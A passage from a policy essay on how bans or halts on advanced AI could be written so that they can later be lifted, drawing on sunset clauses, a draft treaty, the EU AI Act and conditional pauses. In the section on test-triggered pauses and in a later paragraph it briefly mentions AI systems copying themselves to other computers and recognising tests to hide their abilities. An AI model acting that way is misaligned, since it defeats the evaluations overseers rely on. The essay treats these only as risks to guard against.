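| October 2025 | California set rules for companion chatbots, including safeguards against suicide | Tightened |
| November 2025 | The European Commission proposed delaying rules for high-risk uses of AI by up to 16 months | Delay proposed |
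| December 2025 | President Trump ordered federal officials to challenge state AI laws in court | Loosening attempted |
| September 2026 | Senator Sanders and Representative Casar proposed banning superintelligence and pausing the most advanced AI | Still in committee |

The law on sexual images passed the House of Representatives by 409 votes to 2, and the chatbot law followed the suicides of teenagers who had confided in chatbots. Both responded to victims whom the public could identify. California's law on the largest developers addresses catastrophic risks, but it relies on developers publishing plans and reporting incidents, and gives no official the power to stop a launch. The table lists only some of the laws, and legislators may also have found the narrower ones easier to pass because they cost the industry little. The table at least shows that lawmakers have not rushed to ban advanced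 AI out of an exaggerated fear of harms from acting.

The mood became more cautious in 2026, even among AI workers and the heads of the largest labs, although no AI had killed large numbers of people. Fear of a catastrophe can therefore influence politics before there are any victims, but it has not yet led to a pause.

### How a ban would change the incentives

Once a ban was in force, doing nothing would keep AI illegal, so omission bias would work against lifting the ban. The officials in charge would be in much the same position as drug regulators. Investigators would know whom to blame if an approved system caused even a modest accident, but nobody could prove which patients a safe system would have saved if officials rejected it. The industry that now lobbies for speed would also be poorer, at least under a broad ban.

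Public pressure can sometimes overcome this caution. Seidman notes that the FDA probably approved L-dopa, a treatment for Parkinson's disease, partly because members of Congress took an interest in it. But L-dopa already existed, and doctors had seen it help patients who could barely move, whereas supporters of a banned superintelligence could not point to anyone it had helped.

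## How to write restrictions that can be lifted

Officials who would get no blame for keeping a ban are unlikely to end it on their own initiative, so whether it ends depends largely on how it was written. Drafters can make a ban last until someone repeals it or have it expire unless someone renews it. They can also specify what evidence would justify lifting it and who decides whether that evidence exists.

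### What it is worth to wait for a test

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, explained why it can be better to postpone an irreversible step. Arrow and Fisher considered a stretch of wilderness. Building on it brings immediate profits, but nobody can restore the wilderness if people later find that they value it more. Waiting keeps both choices open while people learn. An OECD text on cost-benefit analysis calls the value of what people learn by waiting "quasi-option value". It exists only if the future is uncertain, the step is irreversible, and the delay brings new information.

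The same reasoning applies to AI. Let a good outcome be worth 100, the present state of the world 30, and catastrophe 0. Building superintelligence now, with a 20% risk of catastrophe, is then worth 80. Suppose that researchers could first develop a test that reveals whether the system is dangerous, and that the wait costs 2. There is an 80% chance that the test shows the system to be safe, and people then build it. Otherwise they keep the world they have. Waiting is worth

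0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 30 − 2 = 84

All of the gain comes from the test, because waiting doesn't make the system safer in this example. A halt in which nobody learned anything would be worth 78, less than building immediately.

Now let *q* be the chance that governments never lift the halt, whatever the test shows. A permanent halt leaves the world at 28, its present value minus the cost of waiting. Halting is better than building now only if

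(1 − *q*) × 84 + *q* × 28 > 80

which means when *q* is below 4/56, or about 7%.

An overcautious test does the same harm as a government that never lifts the halt, because in both cases nobody launches a safe system. If the test catches every dangerous system but fails more than about 7% of safe ones, the gain disappears even when governments always act on the result. If there is also a 4% chance that governments never lift the halt, the test can fail only about 3% of safe systems before the gain disappears.

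The limit on *q* rises with the initial risk, and is 37% when that risk is 50%. When the initial risk is 5%, waiting isn't worthwhile even if the halt is certain to end.

Arrow and Fisher's argument favours waiting because waiting is the reversible choice. The OECD text notes that a policy's costs can also be irreversible. A halt that nobody can lift is an example, and it lacks the reversibility that justified it.

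### Who has to act

Lawmakers have several devices for keeping a restriction reversible. They differ mainly in what happens if nobody does anything.

| Device | What keeps the restriction in force | Who judges | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunset clause | A vote to renew it by a set date | Legislators | They renew it out of habit, or let it lapse through deadlock |
| Mandatory review | Inaction after the review | Whoever writes the review | Officials publish a report and change nothing |
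| Condition for lifting | Inaction until somebody declares the condition met | Whoever the law names, if anyone | The condition is vague or impossible to meet |
| Revisable threshold | Inaction, at the latest figure | Usually a technical body | Officials only ever tighten it |
| Exemption for safety research | Whatever sustains the main restriction | The body that grants exemptions | It is too narrow for useful research, or wide enough to hide forbidden work |
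| Body that can approve as well as forbid | Refusal of each application | The body's own experts | It never approves anything, or falls under the industry's influence |
| Withdrawal clause | Governments choosing to stay | Each government | Leaving costs too much, or one departure starts a race |

A sunset clause makes omission bias favour lifting a ban, because the ban ends if nobody acts. Its supporters have to win a vote to keep it, while its opponents only have to block that vote. But inaction would also end a ban that was still necessary.

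*Sunsets Are for Suckers* (Underhill and Ayres, 2022) describes a less common device, the conditional sunset, which makes a rule's expiry depend on evidence. For example, a two-year halt on large training runs could expire unless a panel found that the danger remained. In a permissive version, legislators would still have to vote for renewal after such a finding. In a mandatory version, the finding alone would extend the halt, and legislators would have to vote to stop it. The mandatory version prevents legislative deadlock from ending a necessary halt, but it gives the panel nearly all the power. If the panel's members were as afraid of blame as drug regulators are, they could extend the halt indefinitely by finding a remaining danger every two years.

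Underhill and Ayres also mention the repeal of the American ban on openly gay soldiers, an example of a restriction lifted once a condition was met. In December 2010 Congress voted to end the ban 60 days after the president, the defence secretary and the country's highest-ranking officer certified that the armed forces were ready. They did so in July 2011, and the ban ended that September. The process was quick because all three supported repeal. The law set no deadline for certification, so a president who opposed repeal could have withheld it indefinitely. An AI law with a similar condition would need a deadline for the decision and a rule for what happens if the deadline is missed.

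### What happened to laws with expiry dates

An expiry date can end a law that a majority still supports. In 1994 the US Congress banned many semi-automatic "assault weapons" for ten years. In March 2004 the Senate voted 52–47 to extend the ban, but it attached the extension to a bill that senators then rejected, so the ban lapsed in September. Evidence had little to do with the outcome, and researchers who had studied the ban's effect on gun crime thought it was too early for a firm conclusion.

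Other temporary laws have lasted for decades. Britain passed the Prevention of Terrorism (Temporary Provisions) Act in 1974, and Parliament extended it through renewals and new versions until a permanent law replaced it in 2001. Some of the surveillance powers in the American Patriot Act of 2001 were due to expire at the end of 2005, but Congress renewed them repeatedly. When they lapsed in June 2015, Congress restored them within days, although it stopped the government from collecting Americans' phone records in bulk. They lapsed again in March 2020, and Congress has not restored them since. The expiry dates gave critics a chance to win changes, but the powers lasted 14 years past their original expiry date.

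Legislators sometimes set an expiry date without wanting the law to end. *Lasting Legislation* (Kysar, 2011) reports that fewer than two dozen American tax provisions were due to expire in the early 1990s, but more than a hundred were a decade later. The dates made tax cuts look cheaper in official estimates. Underhill and Ayres give the example of the 2017 tax law, which was projected to cost $1.5 trillion over ten years with its expiry dates and $2.2 trillion without them. Congress made most of the expiring cuts for individuals permanent in July 2025, a few months before they would have ended.

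American states have tried expiry dates on a large scale, mostly for government agencies. Under their sunset laws, an agency closes on a set date unless legislators review its work and renew it. Colorado passed the first such law in 1976, and 36 states had some version by 1982, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Sunset Proposals*. The results were mixed, and some states repealed their laws. A 1990 survey by Richard Kearney, cited by Underhill and Ayres, found that 12 states had stopped their reviews. The reasons included the cost, heavy lobbying, little public participation, and disappointment that the reviews had not closed more agencies.

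*Sunset Legislation in the States* (Baugus and Bose, 2015) describes sunset laws as an important tool for legislatures that want to assert themselves against a dominant executive. If an AI agency had to seek renewal under such a law, legislators might use the occasion to bargain with the president and pay little attention to whether AI had become safe.

Research on expiry dates has produced more evidence about how laws pass than about how they end. According to Underhill and Ayres, Frank Fagan and Firat Bilgel examined 1,025 bills from the Congress of 2007–2009 and found that about 13% of the bills with a time limit became law, compared with 5% of the permanent ones. Fagan and Bilgel also estimated that adding a sunset clause to a bill with no other time limit raised its chance of passing by about 60%.

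Underhill and Ayres surveyed 1,639 American adults to test whether expiry dates increase public support for laws. Each participant read one proposed law on drug overdoses or on the health of people with Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes. The law was liberal, conservative or neutral, and had no expiry date, an ordinary sunset clause, or a sunset clause that depended on an evaluation. Overall, expiry dates did not increase support. They made liberals more willing to accept conservative laws, but had no such effect on conservatives who read liberal ones. The survey took place in autumn 2019 and covered only two topics, so it is weak evidence about how people would respond to a halt on AI.

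These findings suggest that a sunset clause could make an AI halt easier to pass in Congress, though not necessarily more popular. They don't show how often temporary restrictions end on time. In the cases above, laws continued past their expiry dates when security agencies or taxpayers wanted to keep them, and the weapons ban lapsed when the parties could not agree. Whether an AI halt ended might likewise depend more on who controlled the legislature when it was due to expire than on the state of safety research.

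Kysar recommends a presumption against temporary laws. She argues that legislators can use the threat of expiry to extract favours from interest groups, and that businesses and governments cannot plan properly when they don't know which laws will survive. Under a temporary restriction, an AI company might keep lobbyists and idle data centres ready for every renewal date. But she would apply the presumption less strictly to emergency and experimental laws, and a short halt for safety research could count as both.

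### The two conditions in the 2025 statement

The Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition* gives the full wording of the October 2025 statement. The statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence that would stay in place until two conditions were met. One is a "broad scientific consensus" that developers can build it safely and keep it under control. The other is "strong public buy-in".

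Governments could lift the prohibition once both conditions were met, but they would not have to. The statement does not specify who decides whether the conditions are met or when anyone should check. These omissions are understandable in two lines written to attract signatures. But a law with the same wording would leave the ban in place by default, and opponents of AI could always say the consensus was not yet broad enough.

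The scientific condition would be hard to meet. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) cites a 2023 survey of researchers from leading AI conferences. In that survey, 38% of respondents saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform humans at every task. Many of them would have to change their minds before there was a consensus on safety. A lawmaker could make the condition more precise by naming a panel and the majority required, but then the choice of panel members could decide the result.

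Requiring public buy-in before lifting restrictions would answer the complaint that developers are gambling with the lives of people who never agreed to it, but the condition is vague. thezvi reports in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* that the organisers' polling found 64% agreement with the statement's position and 5% support for the status quo. It is unclear whether a bare majority in favour of building superintelligence would be enough, and in which countries. Taiwan's government still wants "social consensus" before it restarts a nuclear plant, although about 62% of voters supported ending its anti-nuclear policy in the referendum of November 2026. An AI law could avoid this problem by setting a referendum date and a winning margin in advance.

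### The draft treaty of November 2025

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns for a halt. They have written a complete draft treaty, to begin with the United States and China and then take in as many other countries as possible. They want it to last until AI development is no longer catastrophically dangerous, which they say could take decades. The conditions they suggest for lifting it include:

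- a strong research field with a record, over several years, of solving problems in making AI safe
- established agreement that the methods work on superintelligence
- strong controls on misuse and on the spread of dangerous systems
- a cautious AI project under worldwide monitoring

Governments might also want solutions to unemployment and the concentration of power before ending the treaty. Each added requirement would make the treaty harder to end. Scher and colleagues discuss these conditions in their explanation of the treaty, but the treaty has unlimited duration, and its draft articles on revision and duration contain none of the conditions.

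The draft is more flexible about the limits themselves. It bans training runs that use more than 10^24 computing operations and allows those below 10^22 without supervision. Runs in between need written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors. A technical body can propose new limits. Its director can change them immediately if waiting would be a security risk, but the change lapses after 30 days unless an executive council approves it. The council's only initial members are the United States and China, and each has a veto. The director's emergency power is useful mainly for tightening the limits, since a delay in loosening them would rarely endanger security.

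The technical body can also grant exemptions for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and anything else its director considers safe, again subject to a veto. Some exempt projects could go above the 10^24 limit under supervision. The body can test legally trained models and use the results to revise the limits. The draft treaty therefore lets officials relax the halt in small steps but does not require them to.

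Ending the halt altogether would be much harder. A review conference meets every three years, but only the council can amend the treaty, and all its members must agree. Other countries can only make recommendations.

The default can greatly affect how long a halt lasts, even when the governments' preferences are the same. Suppose that at each review, the United States and China each have a 20% chance of wanting to end the halt, independently of each other. If both must agree to end it, the chance of it ending is 4% per review, and it has about a 66% chance of still being in force after ten reviews, or thirty years. If both must agree to continue it, as under a sunset clause, the chance of it continuing is 64% per review, and it has only about a 1% chance of lasting through all ten.

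The draft lets a country withdraw with 12 months' notice if extraordinary events have put its supreme interests in danger. Before leaving, it must hand over or disable its large clusters of AI chips and its equipment for making advanced chips. Other members could still use sabotage or military force to stop it from building superintelligence afterwards, so leaving the treaty would not free it from the ban. Scher and colleagues also mention stronger measures, such as chips that stop working unless several governments keep renewing their licences.

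A good reason to make leaving difficult is that the agreement could collapse if one country merely expects its rival to leave. Carlsmith gives an example in which a country faces a 50% risk of extinction if it wins a race to superintelligence, 60% if its rival wins, and 10% if neither rushes. The country will probably prefer to hold back if it expects its rival to do the same, but it has a strong reason to race if it expects its rival to race.

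A fixed expiry date could have the same effect, because each country would prepare to restart as the date approached. Sunset clauses are therefore riskier in a treaty between rivals than in a domestic law.

A treaty's formal duration is a poor guide to how long it will last. Members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty had to decide after 25 years whether to extend it, and in 1995 they extended it indefinitely. The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union had unlimited duration, but the United States left it in 2019, accusing Russia of violations.

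### Review clauses in the European AI Act

Lawmakers drafting a halt could borrow several provisions from the European Union's AI Act. The European Commission, the EU's executive, must consider every year whether to change the Act's lists of banned and high-risk uses. It must also evaluate the whole Act by August 2029 and every four years after that.

The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, and the Commission can change that figure without a new law. The developer can argue that its model doesn't pose such a risk. If the Commission itself designates a model as a systemic risk, the developer can ask it to reconsider after six months. Developers have the strongest interest in relaxing a rule, and this gives them a regular opportunity to present new evidence. The draft treaty has no clear equivalent. The Act also exempts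 systems built solely for scientific research.

The Commission holds its power to make these changes for five years at a time. Unlike a power with an ordinary sunset clause, it renews automatically unless the European Parliament or the member governments object.

The largest change the Commission has proposed came outside the scheduled reviews. In November 2025, when the technical standards that companies needed were late, it proposed delaying the rules for high-risk uses. The rules would take effect some months after the Commission confirmed that the standards and other guidance were ready. Without that confirmation, they would still take effect in December 2027 for most of the listed uses and in August 2028 for AI in products such as machinery.

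The Commission designed this combination of a condition and a final date to delay a restriction, but lawmakers could also use it to end one. A halt could end when a panel certified that a safety standard had been met, or after ten years unless legislators voted to renew it. The final date would prevent a vague condition from keeping the halt in force forever. But it would also allow a dangerous launch if the panel rightly withheld its certificate and the legislature was deadlocked over renewal.

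### Halting development and approving the next step

Carlsmith distinguishes "red-lighting", which means halting further progress, from "green-lighting", which means approving further steps once they are safe enough. A government can halt development without knowing how it will ever approve anything. Some supporters of a halt accept this because they would rather stop the immediate danger and work out the rest later. Carlsmith takes that position seriously but thinks it neglects some of the hardest problems. He doubts that countries could sustain a complete halt for decades, so they might need a way to approve safe projects sooner than they expected.

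He prefers a system in which safety standards apply again at each new level of capability. It would resemble the responsible scaling policies of some AI companies, in which they promise not to develop more capable models until they have suitable safeguards. A permanent halt would be less likely under this system, because regulators would have to judge only the next step and nobody would have to decide once and for all that AI was safe. Regulators could also adjust the standards as circumstances changed, for example if an illegal project was catching up. But a developer could pass many small steps and still reach a system whose dangers the earlier tests had not revealed.

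Within one country, such a system could resemble existing regulation. A company would give an independent regulator a safety case, a detailed argument that its next AI system was safe enough. Carlsmith points out that the American aviation regulator certifies aircraft without building any. Such a regulator would not itself control the most powerful AI, and companies could keep their secrets from one another.

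Rival countries would find it much harder to share a regulator. To assess an American system, the regulator's experts might need to see America's most valuable algorithms. If some of those experts were Chinese, or were secretly working for China, the American government would expect a leak. Leaked algorithms could speed up illegal projects and shorten the time a halt would remain effective. The draft treaty would have this problem even with medium-sized training runs, because developers would have to show their code and data to the technical body. Carlsmith suggests that AI-assisted inspections or more neutral experts might help, but does not claim to have a solution. A worldwide halt could therefore become permanent simply because the participating governments could not agree on how to examine anything new.

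Carlsmith also warns against very high standards for lifting a halt, such as formal proof or an extremely thorough consensus, because the world faces other dangers while it waits. He assumes that 0.75% of people die each year and that the yearly risk of an existential catastrophe from causes other than AI is 0.1%. On those figures, another year's delay is worthwhile if it reduces the risk from AI by at least 0.1 to 1 percentage points, depending on the weight given to future generations. He thinks this would be easy for several years, though perhaps not for decades.

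A law could use that comparison as its condition for lifting a halt, as the timing models suggest. But nobody can measure the risk from superintelligence to within a percentage point, so officials would be relying on experts' guesses. They could still ask those experts each year what the halt had achieved in the past year and what another year was likely to add. Several years without a good answer would be a reason to end the halt or change the research.

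### Pauses that begin when tests show danger

Under a conditional pause, development stops if a model reaches a dangerous level in standard tests, and resumes when the developer provides enough evidence that the danger is under control. For instance, the pause might start when a model can complete 80% of the tasks involved in copying itself to other computers and keeping itself running there.

A pause triggered by test results would be easier to lift, because everyone would know which danger had caused it. Developers would have a specific problem to solve, and regulators could repeat the tests to check the solution. People may support an unconditional halt for many different reasons, so solving one problem would leave the others.

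Supporters of conditional pauses offer several other arguments:

- Researchers can study more capable models before the pause begins.
- Companies don't have to give up anything they are already doing, so they have less reason to resist the law.
- Many people who would oppose a general halt can agree that nobody should build a system that has failed a safety test.
- Test results may give governments the political support for a longer pause than they could obtain today.

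In the earlier example, a conditional pause would be worth 86 if a perfect test already existed, because the test could be used without a halt first. If the test missed a third of dangerous systems, the pause would be worth 84, the same as an unconditional halt that was certain to end and to produce a perfect test. So even a fairly poor test might justify a conditional pause if an unconditional halt had a real chance of becoming permanent.

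The comparison assumes that a test can detect danger before any harm occurs. Scher and colleagues argue that nobody can reliably predict when AI will acquire dangerous abilities, and that governments must halt development before anyone trains such a system. Once one exists, governments would have to control who runs it as well as who trains new ones, which would require more intrusive inspections. Peter Barnett also warns that governments could lose the ability to impose a halt. A system might also recognise a test and hide what it can do.

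Regulators could respond by setting the trigger well below the level they consider dangerous. This makes a late pause less likely but an unnecessary one more likely. If the trigger were low enough, today's models would already exceed it, and the conditional pause would amount to an immediate halt, though one that still had a stated reason and a way to lift it.

### Lifting a halt too easily

Any provision that makes a halt easy to lift also makes it easy to lift too soon. A company that wants to resume can lobby for a weaker test, and a government that fears a rival can declare a condition met before it is. Drafters need to weigh the chance of this against the chance that the halt never ends.

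In the example with a 20% risk, abandoning the halt before the test is ready leaves people with 78, because they have borne the delay and learned nothing from it. Never lifting the halt is a much worse mistake, since it leaves them with only 28, so the halt should be easy to lift. Abandoning the halt early becomes the worse mistake when the risk is above 70%, or above 10% if the present world is worth 90 instead of 30.

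People who agree that a halt is necessary can therefore disagree about how to write it. Someone who believes that superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone has good reason to want vetoes and difficult withdrawal, as in the draft treaty. But someone who puts the risk at 20% and expects enormous benefits should want an early expiry date.

Both could accept some arrangements that make an early end less dangerous. The most useful is to decide in advance what replaces the halt, a step that Germany's government skipped with its nuclear moratorium. An AI halt could expire into a licensing system, under which developers would still need approval for each large training run. If the legislature then deadlocked, regulated development would resume instead of unregulated development.

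Governments could also put the halt and the monitoring of AI chips into separate laws. The halt might last three years and the monitoring much longer. If governments lifted the halt and then discovered a new danger, they would still know where the chips were and could reimpose it. This would preserve option value by keeping both choices open, but a permanent monitoring agency would create some of the dangers of surveillance and entrenched power that critics of a ban fear. The agency would need its own limits and expiry date.

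Governments could also relax a limit gradually, for example by tripling the permitted size of training runs each year if tests found no new danger. Small steps would give people more chances to notice a mistake, but would help little if a system became dangerous suddenly or concealed its abilities.

None of these arrangements can guarantee that a halt ends at the right time. Kysar points out that Congress enforces its own procedural rules and can evade them. A legislature can later remove an expiry date it set, or accept less proof of safety than it first demanded. A treaty binds governments more tightly, which makes a halt harder to abandon early but also makes mistakes in the original text harder to correct.
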